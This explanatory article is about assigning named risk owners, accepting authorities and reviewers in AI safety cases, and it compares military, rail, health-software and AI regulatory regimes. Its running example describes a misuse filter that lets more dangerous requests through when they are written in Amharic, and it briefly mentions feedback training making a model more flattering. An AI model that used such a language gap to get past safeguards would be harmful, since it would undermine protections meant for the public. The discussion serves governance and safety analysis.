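# Named risk owners in AI safety cases and deployment approvals

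## What does it mean to own a risk?

Risk ownership means making a particular person or body answerable for a particular risk. The idea comes from general risk management, which usually defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". This wording is from ISO Guide 73, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2009. The IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, reproduces it under *Risk Owner*.

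Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have started to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from those models. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the early ones for mostly ignoring the existing literature on risk management. Its proposal includes a risk owner, but defines the owner as "a person responsible for the management of a particular risk", so an entity such as a whole department no longer qualifies.

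### One hazard on its way to release

Suppose a developer is about to release a chat model. In front of the model sits a misuse filter, a smaller program that reads each request and blocks the dangerous ones, such as requests for help with writing malicious software. Testers send the filter a hundred such requests in English, and it stops 97. They send the same hundred in Amharic, and it stops 60. (The figures are invented.)

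A hazard is a condition or model behaviour that could lead to harm, whether or not anyone has exploited it yet. Here the hazard is the filter's weakness in Amharic, and the harm would be an attack on somebody's computers. The risk is the likelihood and severity of that harm, so the same hazard can carry very different risks. The risk is small if thirty of the developer's staff have access to the model. It is much larger on a free public app, where even people who don't speak Amharic can use a translation tool to put their requests into it.

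*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two international standards' definitions of risk. ISO 31000, written for organisations of every kind, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. The paper gives priority to the safety standard for frontier AI. That definition also fits better here, because under the broader one a competitor releasing first and a safety filter failing in Amharic would be risks of the same kind, and could compete for the same attention.

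The developer now adds a safeguard that translates every request into English before the filter reads it, and the filter stops 88 of the hundred Amharic requests. The risk that remains with the safeguard in place is the residual risk, and there will nearly always be some. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, treats this as especially true of language models, because the size of many of their risks is uncertain to begin with.

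A hazard log is a live record of every identified hazard, with its owner, safeguards and status. Businesses usually call it a risk register. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) describes a strict version. The log must show which decisions people took, when and why, and nobody may delete an entry. If a hazard stops being relevant, the administrator closes it and records why. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes a lighter version for AI system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system and its safety testing. This log lists potential harms found in exercises such as red teaming, where testers play the attacker. It also includes a score for how probable the hazard is given a certain input, and a description of the guardrails. Its key components do not include an owner.

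A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the example it might contain the claim that the filter stops at least 95 of 100 dangerous requests in every language the app supports. The Amharic result contradicts that claim, so the developer has to improve the filter, weaken the claim or narrow the use. (Dropping Amharic from the app's menu would achieve little, since the model would still understand it.)

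The last term, deployment approval, means the recorded decision to release a model or put it into use, with any conditions. Here, the approval could allow release on the public app, require suspending accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter, and state that it will be withdrawn on 30 April unless the Amharic figure has reached 95.

### Four roles that people confuse

In the example, the risk owner is the head of misuse safeguards, who answers for keeping one identified risk within its agreed limit. Campos and colleagues call this limit a risk tolerance, and one of their examples is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Nobody can check that probability from day to day, so Campos and colleagues translate it into thresholds on things a developer can measure, including how well a safeguard performs. The 95 in 100 is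 one such threshold. The head of safeguards doesn't have to fix the filter personally, but must notice when the figure slips, find people and money to restore it, and tell someone senior if that fails. This is why Packt's textbook chapter *Risk owners and control owners* recommends that the owner be a manager or executive who can supply the budget and the mandate.

An action owner has to carry out one specific task. One engineer must retrain the filter on Amharic examples by 30 April, and a colleague must collect them. Their duties end when those tasks are done, but the risk owner's duty continues because next month's model update may break the filter again.

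Some organisations assign only the tasks. The UK Ministry of Defence reasons that a hazard usually has several controls of different types, so no single person owns the hazard below the official who holds overall delegated authority for the project. Each control has its own owner. For example, the main contractor owns a design change, and the training authority owns a topic in a maintenance course. In the filter example, the engineer and the colleague would each have a clear task, but nobody below the top of the project would be responsible for asking whether the two tasks together are enough.

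The accepting authority is the person or body entitled to decide that a residual risk may be taken. In the example, a release committee under the chief executive decides whether 88 out of 100 is good enough to release on for a few weeks. This is the role that writers most often treat as part of ownership. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* treats owning a risk and accepting it as the same act, since its "risk owner" or duty holder decides whether to accept a risk or spend more on reducing it. In the paper's illustration, which concerns dangerous requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, training on human feedback teaches the model to refuse, and a further method called deliberative alignment reduces the harmful answers that still get through. The risk owner may then "own" or accept a side effect of the feedback training, a greater tendency to flatter users.

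Letting the owner also accept the risk has some advantages, since the owner knows the risk best and one person decides faster than a committee. But in the filter example, the head of safeguards, whose own team is late with the Amharic fix, would decide whether the lateness matters. With a separate accepting authority, somebody else has to agree on the record.

The independent reviewer checks the evidence and has no stake in the answer. An evaluator from outside the safeguards team might rerun the Amharic test with new translators and find that the original requests were stilted, machine-translated text that no real user would type. The 88 could then turn out to be 70. The reviewer reports what the evidence supports, but does not repair the filter or accept the risk. Campos and colleagues propose a similar audit function, shielded from peer pressure so that it can challenge decisions.

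In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) says overseers must be both independent and knowledgeable, but acknowledges that these requirements are in tension, since the most useful knowledge of an organisation tends to come from experience and friendships inside it. For example, the person best placed to spot a weak Amharic test may well be someone who used to build such tests.

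In a small company, one person will hold more than one of these roles. A risk owner can also do the repair work with little trouble, but a reviewer who owns the risk cannot review it independently.

### Doing the work and answering for it

Risk managers often separate responsibility, which is doing the work, from accountability, which is answering for the result. The engineer is responsible for retraining the filter, but the head of safeguards is accountable for the Amharic risk, even if the engineer does everything right and the figure still stalls at 90.

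A risk owner has to answer to someone. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, in which an accountable actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and possibly impose sanctions. The paper adds that any such arrangement must settle who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. A spreadsheet that lists the "Head of safeguards" as a risk's owner settles who is accountable and, if the entry is specific, for what. It leaves open whether anyone will ever question that person about the risk. The paper also notes that the accountable actor need not be the one who caused the harm. An organisation can choose someone for their position or their ability to explain, and risk ownership relies on this.

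Everyday usage is looser. Campos and colleagues write "responsible" where ISO Guide 73 has "accountability", and philosophers use "responsibility" for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) makes a distinction that is more useful than the choice of word. People can assign responsibility to settle who was at fault, or to settle what someone must do from now on. Owning a risk means being responsible in the second sense.

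The three lines are a common way of spreading such duties across a company. The Institute of Internal Auditors' updated version of the standard model (IIA 2020) puts the lines under the oversight of a board or other governing body. Schuett (2022) explains in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that the first line runs the risky activity and manages its risks, the second supports, monitors and challenges the first, and the third, internal audit, gives the board an independent view of both. For an AI developer, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests the research team as first line, the risk, legal, security and technical safety teams as second, and internal audit as third. Risk owners and action owners would normally sit in the first line and reviewers in the second or third. This can go wrong if the technical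 safety team counts as second line but also builds the misuse filter, because it is then monitoring its own product. Schuett reports other criticisms. Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya object that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", and another criticism is that the second line may see only what the first chooses to show it.

### The problem of many hands

That complaint is older than the three lines. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called it the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson thought the two usual responses, pointing to the hierarchy or to the collective, distort the idea of responsibility. He favoured asking whether what each person did or failed to do helped cause the outcome, and whether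 ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

The 2017 essay argues against an excuse that matters a lot for hazards, "If I don't do it, someone else will." This is often true in a large organisation, because people are replaceable. But if it excuses one person, it excuses everyone else too, and then nobody is responsible.

Hazards can go unattended in the same way. Several people might know about the Amharic gap: the tester who found it, the engineer who trained the filter mostly on English, the product manager who added Amharic as a language option, and the policy lead who read the summary. Each has a decent reason to think that one of the others is dealing with it, so the gap could still be there a month later even if nobody was lazy or dishonest.

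The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in a 1996 essay, and returned to it in the 2022 paper she wrote with Cooper and others. In the essay, she found many hands at four levels. Companies produce software without any one person making all the decisions. Separate groups, some of them outside the company, write separate modules. The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. It also runs on hardware that can fail in ways that look like software faults. Cooper and colleagues add that machine learning makes the problem worse. One group frames the task, while others choose the data, train the model and monitor it after release. Any of them may start from a model that another company trained, which is also the work of many hands. The translation step in the example could easily be a model of this kind.

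The standard case in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several causes, including software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, overconfidence and inadequate follow-up of accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person. The weak follow-up bears most directly on ownership, because people were receiving information about a hazard and too little happened in response.

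Nissenbaum described a second barrier that applies to the filter, the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning has made this excuse more plausible, because every statistical model makes some errors. An agreed limit on the rate of missed requests still largely removes the excuse, because the head of safeguards is then responsible for keeping the rate within that limit, not for every request that slips through.

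Thompson proposes that an organisation designate specific individuals or groups as overseers in advance, so that if they neglect the task everyone knows whom to blame, even when many hands produced the disaster. Thompson concedes the irony that this creates more hands, though ones "with more precisely defined responsibilities". These overseers watch over the structure of an organisation rather than one hazard each, so applying the argument to a single line in a hazard log extends it. Thompson also focuses on where responsibility should lie and says little about follow-through, meaning whether people fix or control a recorded hazard on time and keep it that way.

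### What a requirement can demand

Laws, standards and company policies that call for ownership vary in how much they ask. From weakest to strongest, they can demand:

1. A role for risk in general. PM-29, a US government security control that Open Security Architecture's *PM-29 Risk Management Program Leadership Roles* reproduces, has an organisation appoint a senior accountable official for risk management. One appointment satisfies that part of the control, however many hazards the organisation has.
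2. A role for each risk. The Secure Controls Framework's *Risk Owner* (2026) control calls for a risk owner for every item in the risk register. If "owner" has its ISO meaning, "Safeguards team" is an acceptable entry for the Amharic gap.
3. A named person for each risk. The entry must identify one human being. The definition in Campos and colleagues comes close, since their owner has to be a person, although a definition alone does not oblige anyone to write the name down.

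Publishing a name does not by itself move a requirement up the scale. A law requiring every developer to disclose the name of its chief risk officer would still belong on the lowest step, because it would not connect that officer to the Amharic gap or any other particular hazard. The scale also does not measure authority. Naming a junior analyst with no budget satisfies the strongest requirement, even though that analyst may be able to do less than an unnamed vice-president.

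Naming an individual is the strongest step, but the name can be out of date within weeks because people resign, change teams and go on leave. A title such as "head of misuse safeguards" remains correct whoever holds the post, but the post can stand empty for months without anyone noticing that its risks have no owner. Naming a team spreads responsibility across many people again, which ownership was supposed to prevent. An entry with the post, its current holder and the date that person took over avoids most of these problems, provided someone has the job of updating it.

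## How do safety-critical industries assign owners?

The strictest of these requirements, a named person for each hazard, is rare even in industries that have managed dangerous machinery for decades. US military system safety, British defence, European railways and English health software all keep careful records of hazards, but none routinely requires a named individual for each one. The US military records which official accepted each risk. British military aviation makes a few commanders personally accountable for all the risk to life from their aircraft. European rail law requires an organisation as the owner of each hazard, and the English health standards require one clinician for a whole system.

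### US military: bigger risks need more senior signatures

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) describes how a military program and its contractors should find hazards, reduce the risks and get someone to accept the remaining risk. It binds them when a contract requires it. The current edition is an amendment from September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's standards catalogue (*MIL-STD-882E Change 1*, 2023). Slides from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA, 2024) report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that the Air Force would prepare a new edition if the plan were approved.

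Under the 2012 text, engineers give each hazard two grades. Severity runs from Catastrophic (a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million) through Critical and Marginal to Negligible (at worst, an injury that costs no working day, minimal environmental damage or a loss under $100,000). Probability describes how likely the accident is. The two grades together give a risk level:

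| Probability, over the life of one item | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A): likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B): will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C): likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D): unlikely, but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
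| Improbable (E): so unlikely that it may never occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth probability level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist. No amount of training, warnings or protective clothing can move a hazard to this level.

In defence programs, the level of a risk determines who may accept it. *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a Department of Defense instruction on engineering, lets the program manager accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to the level of the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, who runs buying for a whole service such as the Army. The responsible official must accept each risk before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to it. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users must also agree beforehand, and the Department of Defense standard requires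 this representative to be a peer of the official who accepts the risk.

Suppose the Army is developing a truck, and the hydraulic line for its winch runs a few centimetres from the exhaust. The hazard is that the line could leak onto hot metal, which would cause a fire in the cab. A fire could kill the driver, so the severity is Catastrophic. The engineers think a fire is likely at some point in a truck's life, so the probability is Occasional. Together, these ratings give the hazard the code 1C, which means the risk is High.

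The standard ranks the possible remedies, starting with the most effective:

1. Choose a design without the hazard, such as an electric winch.
2. Change the design to make the accident rarer or milder, for instance by moving the line away from the exhaust.
3. Add an engineered feature such as a metal shield.
4. Add a warning device that detects leaks.
5. Rely on labels, procedures, training and protective equipment. For hazards that are Catastrophic or Critical, programs should avoid using only these.

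An electric winch would cost too much, so the program moves the line and adds a shield. Tests suggest that a fire is now unlikely but still possible. A fire could still kill, so the severity hasn't changed, but the code is now 1D and the risk is Serious. A program executive officer can accept the risk once the users' representative has agreed.

Meanwhile, soldiers want to try out three prototypes that still have the old line. The trial carries its own risk, still 1C, so the component acquisition executive has to accept that risk before anybody drives. According to 2012 NDIA slides, an acceptance holds only for a specific configuration, set of operating limits and environment, and officials should accept a risk at its current level when the system enters service, which may be worse than the level the program hopes to reach later.

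A year after the trucks enter service, mechanics report several leaks that reached the exhaust. If the engineers raise the probability back to Occasional, the program executive officer's signature is no longer enough and the decision returns to the acquisition executive. The program office has to maintain the hazard record throughout the truck's life, partly to catch changes like this, so a hazard that the engineers have reduced but not removed is never fully closed.

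#### Who owns the hydraulic line?

MIL-STD-882E requires a hazard tracking system, but the system's mandatory contents don't include an owner. It must record the hazard, the accidents it could cause, the risk assessments, the possible and chosen safeguards, the hazard's status, proof that the safeguards work, and the risk acceptances. Thacker (2012), in a conference talk also titled *MIL-STD-882E*, sets these items beside the longer list in the optional Task 106, which a program can add to a contract. That list includes "action person(s)" and their part of the organisation, as well as a log of changes to the record. Thacker expected budget and the potential for severe accidents, among other things, to determine which optional tasks a program bought.

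An action person is an action owner, such as the engineer who has to move the line. Task 106 also asks for the accepting authority's title and organisation, the date of acceptance and the location of the signed document. So even the fuller version lists who must act and which office accepted the risk, but not a person whose job is to keep that risk within its limit. In practice, the program manager has that job for every hazard on the program.

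The lead systems engineer works for the program manager, and the engineer's risk assessment determines whether the program manager may accept the risk. This creates an incentive to rate the risk lower. If the truck fire were Improbable instead of Remote, the risk would be Medium, and the program manager could sign alone, without asking the program executive officer or the users' representative. Under the standard, real data on how often things fail are preferable, and Improbable generally means less than one in a million. But where the data are missing, engineers have to choose between phrases such as "unlikely, but possible" and "so unlikely", and even honest engineers can drift towards the one that makes approval easier.

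*The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), a local supplement from the Air Force test centre Arnold Engineering Development Complex, puts the chance of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1. Engineers therefore can't grade an accident as less likely than Occasional if one of the main safeguards depends on a person doing something. The supplement also sets who accepts each level of risk and how often it must be reviewed. The centre's commander accepts high risks, which the centre reviews every year. A group or division head accepts serious risks, which are reviewed every two years, and a squadron head accepts the rest, which are reviewed every three. Any modification to the system also triggers a new review.

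The official titles in a rule like this can change. In November 2025 the US government announced that it would reorganise the program executive offices under portfolio acquisition executives, each a "single accountable official" (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). The Air Force made the switch on 4 July 2026. The Air Force acquisition notice *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (AFACPO, 2026) treats the two titles as synonymous in its process guidance until the relevant policies change. Presumably a portfolio executive now accepts serious risks in the Air Force, though being accountable for a whole portfolio of weapons is much broader than owning one hydraulic line.

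#### When nobody can estimate the probability

Software doesn't fit the matrix well, because nobody can look up how often a new program will fail. The Department of Defense standard replaces probability with the amount of control the software has. Its categories range from software that acts on dangerous hardware before anyone can step in, at the top, to software with no influence on safety, at the bottom. Control and severity together determine how much checking the developers must do. If autonomous software could cause a death, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety.

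If they skip some of that work, the program must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The program manager must then either pay for the missing analysis or prepare a formal case for somebody senior to accept a high risk. The level recorded for missing work is lower for software with less control or milder consequences.

Under this approach, an unfinished analysis counts as a risk that someone must sign for. This is sensible because in many organisations it would just leave a blank in the record, which is easy to overlook.

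### British defence and the loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe, and that the danger had been part of the aircraft's design for decades.

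In the years before the accident, the Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE Systems left many hazards "open", meaning that work on them was unfinished, or "unclassified", meaning that nobody had graded the risk, but it presented the job to the ministry as complete.

Each party relied on another. The head of the ministry's project team had delegated the safety case to a relatively junior manager. The team trusted BAE Systems and didn't check its reports carefully. QinetiQ, which was supposed to check the reports, supported the sign-off without having read them. The project team later graded the remaining hazards itself, on grounds that Haddon-Cave found badly inadequate. Many of those involved also assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for some 30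 years. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss.

The head of the project team held a formal delegation of authority for airworthiness, so someone senior was already named as responsible. But nobody had to know the state of each open hazard before signing. Under a rule like the American one for software, the unclassified hazards could have counted as high or serious risks until somebody assessed them, and a senior official would have had to accept them in writing. That might have exposed the gaps, but it might also have led to hasty gradings, which is roughly what the project team produced anyway. The Review also blamed cost-cutting and years of reorganisation at the ministry, so this case doesn't show how much difference clearer ownership alone would have made.

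#### Commanders as duty holders

After the Review, the ministry created an internal regulator called the Military Aviation Authority and a system of duty holders. A duty holder is a named senior officer who is personally accountable for the risk to life from the flying under their command. There are three levels. The delivery duty holder is typically the commander of an air station, the operating duty holder is a more senior commander, and the senior duty holder is the head of the service.

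Duty holders have to keep risks tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under this British legal test, they must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A duty holder who can't reduce a risk that far with the money and people available has to refer it to the next level up. If a risk is intolerable, flying has to stop.

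The duty holder system makes the people who choose whether to fly accountable for the risk. On the Nimrod, much of the argument about hazards had taken place between a project office and its contractors, some way from the crews. The system also differs from the American arrangement, where the official who signs generally manages equipment purchases and the user's representative only has to concur. A duty holder both owns the risk and, up to a point, has the authority to accept it. This creates a conflict of interest, but duty holders must refer some risks upwards, which limits it.

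A duty holder owns a whole activity. A station commander might answer for hundreds of hazards on several types of aircraft, and has to depend on others to report which ones are getting worse.

#### The hazard log underneath

Under the UK Ministry of Defence procedure, projects record individual hazards in a hazard log. The procedure assigns owners to controls, not hazards, so its suggested hazard entry covers the description, severity, probability and remedies but has no line for an owner. A Project Safety Committee regularly reviews outstanding issues to make sure that people complete their actions and resolve unacceptable risks.

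If one of a hazard's controls is an operating procedure that nobody will write until the equipment is nearly finished, the hazard should stay open in the meantime. Any argument that the risk is ALARP remains provisional until the project has confirmed that every action is complete. Equipment shouldn't enter service, or even a risky trial, before someone has formally declared its risks ALARP. The safety procedure does allow a project to declare a risk ALARP with safeguards still outstanding, but only in military circumstances and under strict guidelines. This exception is understandable in a war, but teams that are running late will be especially tempted to use it.

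Only the hazard log's administrator can add, edit or close entries; everyone else has read-only access. This prevents a project engineer from removing a hazard from the log before a review. However, the administrator may know much less about a hazard than the people who have to ask for its entry to be closed.

A project can transfer a hazard to another project more easily than it can close one. It sends the information to the person with delegated authority for the other area and records having done so. The procedure doesn't require the sender to wait for a reply, so the first project's log will show that the hazard went to the right place even if the recipient disagrees or has just changed jobs.

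### European railways: the receiver has to agree

A handover like that would be unsafe on a railway, because many hazards cross the boundary between companies. One company builds the train, another runs it, a third looks after the track, and a fourth may do the maintenance. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out how they should assess a change to the railway and divide responsibility for the hazards it brings.

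The "proposer" leads the process. This is the organisation that wants to make the change, such as a train operator, a track manager or a manufacturer seeking approval for a new train. It must keep a hazard record, which must "clearly identify the actor(s) in charge of controlling each hazard". This is the only one of the four regimes with a firm requirement to assign every hazard. But an "actor" is a party such as a company, and the regulation's definition of a hazard record refers to the organisation that has to manage the hazard. The regulation doesn't require the name of a person inside that organisation.

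The proposer must agree with the parties concerned who will meet each safety requirement, and it can't give a party duties beyond that party's responsibility and "domain of control". For example, a track manager can't simply make a train manufacturer responsible for leaves on the line.

Transferring a hazard follows a similar principle. Suppose a manufacturer finds that its new train takes too long to stop on greasy autumn rails. Better brakes would solve only part of the problem, and the remaining safeguard is to clean the rails more often, which the manufacturer can't do. It must get the track manager's agreement before it transfers the hazard. Even then, it can't record the hazard as controlled until the track manager has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution. If the track manager refuses the transfer, the proposer must find a solution.

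A powerful company can still press a weaker one to agree under this rule. But the rule prevents the most common way of losing a hazard, where the sender considers the matter closed while the receiver doesn't know about it. Waiting for an answer delays the sender, who needs a change approved and so has a reason to follow up.

The regulation also requires anyone who discovers that a safeguard is inadequate to tell the proposer, who tells the party operating it. That party must then warn everyone affected, including the users of any other systems it knows rely on the same safeguard. If the rail-cleaning vehicles prove useless in heavy rain, for example, operators who had nothing to do with the new train should hear about it.

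#### Who accepts the risk

The proposer is responsible for accepting the risk and signs a written declaration that all identified hazards and associated risks "are controlled to an acceptable level". The proposer can justify a risk by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one that has already proved safe, or estimating the risk directly. The regulation sets numerical limits for some technical failures. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the regulation requires no further risk reduction once the failure is shown to happen no more than once in a billion operating hours.

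The party that wants the change thus also decides whether it is safe enough. The main check is an independent assessment body, which examines how the proposer carried out the process and the results. The body can't veto the change, and the proposer may disagree with its report if it justifies and documents why. For changes that need official authorisation, the national safety authority can demand more checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. These limits make it easier to sell the same train in several countries, which is one of the regulation's aims, but they also mean that a lot depends on the quality of the first assessment.

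The full process applies only to significant changes. Unless national rules determine whether a change is significant, the proposer decides, using criteria such as its novelty, its complexity, the worst credible outcome and how easily the railway could reverse the change. The proposer must also consider recent safety-related changes that it judged insignificant, so that nobody can avoid the process by splitting a large change into smaller ones. If a change affects safety but isn't significant, the proposer only has to document why.

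Once a change is in operation, the hazard record passes to the train operator or track manager that runs the system and becomes part of its everyday safety management. This keeps the record with an organization that is still involved if the manufacturer leaves.

### English health software: one clinician on each side

Software for hospitals and clinics has a similar division between those who make a system and those who use it, and England's health service has a standard for each. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy them, such as hospital trusts. The 2018 editions, published by NHS Digital, require each side to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and produce a clinical safety case report.

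The clinical safety officer must be a suitably qualified clinician with a current professional registration, such as a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. It makes sense to require a clinician because an engineer would miss many of the hazards. For example, a prescribing system may store a dose correctly but display it where a tired nurse will read it as the dose for another drug. Professional registration also makes the officer answerable to a body outside the company, which the program manager of a military truck generally isn't.

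Both officers are needed because neither can see the whole hazard. Suppose the prescribing system gives the right warnings about drug interactions only if the hospital keeps its local drug list up to date. The manufacturer's officer can discover this dependence and tell the hospital about it in the safety case report. Only the hospital's officer can find out that the pharmacist who used to update the list has retired. The hospital therefore has to do its own analysis and keep its own log, and can't rely on the manufacturer's safety case alone.

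Here too, each officer is named for a whole product or deployment rather than a single hazard. That may work well for a small product with twenty hazards. In a large hospital, one officer may look after dozens of systems, so readers learn little from the officer's name about who is watching the drug list.

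## What do laws and codes require of AI developers?

None of the main laws and codes for frontier AI developers requires them to name an owner for each risk. The European Union's code of practice goes furthest. Under its model arrangement, the executives who run research or product development own the risks that their work creates. California and New York have passed binding laws, but a developer can comply with both without naming an owner for any risk. The White House accord of September 2026 and two well-known management standards are voluntary.

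The table places each of them on the earlier scale, where 1 is a role for risk in general, 2 is a role for each risk, and 3 is a named person for each risk.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Who has to be responsible? | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 8 | No, but it offers a way to comply with a law that does | Executives who run research or products, and managers below them | 1, and partway to 2 |
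| California's SB 53 | Yes | Nobody in particular | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, first version | No longer; replaced in March 2026 | Senior personnel, for compliance | 1 |
| New York's RAISE Act, final version | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Nobody in particular, apart from three contacts for official inquiries | None |
| White House accord | No | A monitoring team, an outside auditor and a board committee | 1 at most |
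| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | Holders of roles that top management assigns | 1 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | Holders of roles that the organisation documents | 1 |

### The EU code: whoever creates the risk owns it

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly models at the frontier of capability that could do large-scale harm. Companies can meet those duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by other suitable means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Commitment 8 of the Code's safety chapter contains the rules on responsibility, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter in full. Independent experts drafted the chapter assuming that it would concern only about 5 to 15 companies.

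Measure 8.1, the first part of Commitment 8, lists four responsibilities and describes who might hold them:

- Oversight means watching over the company's whole process for assessing and reducing systemic risk. A committee of the board does this, such as a risk or audit committee, or else another suitable independent body.
- Ownership means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents. It belongs to executives who also run the business activities that may create the risks, such as a head of research or a head of product. They pass lower-level duties to the managers of particular research areas or products, and a complex company may add more layers.
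- Support and monitoring includes carrying out risk assessments. At least one executive has this job, for example a chief risk officer, and that executive must not also run research, product development or any other core business that may produce the risk.
- Assurance means telling the board whether the company's procedures and safeguards are adequate. A head of internal audit might do this, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

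These are the same three lines, with the board above them, but the choice of owner is unusual. In the Amharic example, the head of misuse safeguards owned the risk. If that risk were large enough to count as systemic, the owner, following the Code's example, would be the head of product, with the manager of the chat app underneath. The head of safeguards builds the protection but doesn't run the activity that creates the risk.

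There is a good argument for making a head of product the risk owner, since they can delay the app, limit it to vetted users or pay for more testing out of the launch budget, while a head of safeguards could only request most of those things. British military aviation makes commanders duty holders for much the same reason. But a head of product presumably has a launch date to meet, and so has more reason than most people to decide that 88 out of 100 is fine. The separate monitoring executive is supposed to counter this, and it helps that this executive carries out the risk assessments, because the owner then can't simply grade the risk down. But Measure 8.1 doesn't give the monitoring executive any power to stop a release.

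Passing responsibility from executives to managers also doesn't give each risk an owner, because responsibility is divided by the company's activities. Suppose the same filter protects both the chat app and a coding assistant. Two product managers would each own their product's share of the Amharic gap, and nobody below the head of product would own all of it. If the model's training were part of the cause, the head of research would own a share too, and the chief executive might be the only person above both executives. A company could fix this, and reach the second step of the scale, by assigning each systemic risk to one manager across all products. The Code permits this but doesn't require it.

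The four responsibilities do not include an accepting authority. Signatories must decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before they put it on the market. Their report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, must describe how they decided to proceed. Each company's own governance procedures determine who makes that decision. A company could therefore let the head of product both own a risk and accept it, as long as the report described the process.

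#### What "presumed to be fulfilled" means

The obligation in Measure 8.1 is fairly loose. Signatories must clearly define the four responsibilities and allocate them across the levels of the organisation, "as suitable" for its structure and complexity. The board committee, the head of research and the independent risk officer are in a separate list of conditions, and the measure is "presumed to be fulfilled" if a company meets all of those conditions.

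In practice, this works like a safe harbour. A company with the listed structure can expect the AI Office to start by assuming it has complied. A company with a different structure, such as one where the chief executive personally owns every systemic risk, hasn't necessarily broken the Code, but it has to make its own case that responsibilities are clear. The presumption applies only if the company follows the conditions "as appropriate" for the risks from its models. The AI Office could presumably still object if a company filled all the listed posts with people who had no time for the work.

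Small and mid-sized companies get easier conditions. A single board member can handle oversight, and the board can check the company's procedures periodically instead of relying on an audit function. These companies still need an executive who monitors systemic risk, but their conditions omit the ban on that executive also running research or products. Omitting the ban is realistic for a company with four executives, but it removes the main protection against an overly optimistic risk owner.

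#### Resources and culture

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of resources to everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1. These resources must include people, money, computing power and access to information, in amounts appropriate to the risk.

Listing computing power is sensible. Retraining the filter on Amharic examples and testing it properly may use the same chips that another team needs for the next model, so an owner with money but no chips would have to wait. Information matters just as much, because the manager of a chat app may have no automatic right to see the red team's results. However, the list doesn't include authority, so an owner could have all four resources and still be unable to postpone a release.

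Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, so that people with these responsibilities take a "reasoned and balanced approach". Its examples of healthy signs include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, internal reports that lead to action, and no retaliation against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. These are only examples, but they matter to risk owners, who mostly learn about hazards from other people. Those people may stay quiet if they have seen a colleague lose a promotion for reporting a problem.

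#### Who gets to see the names

A signatory's safety framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk. The AI Office receives the framework, but signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

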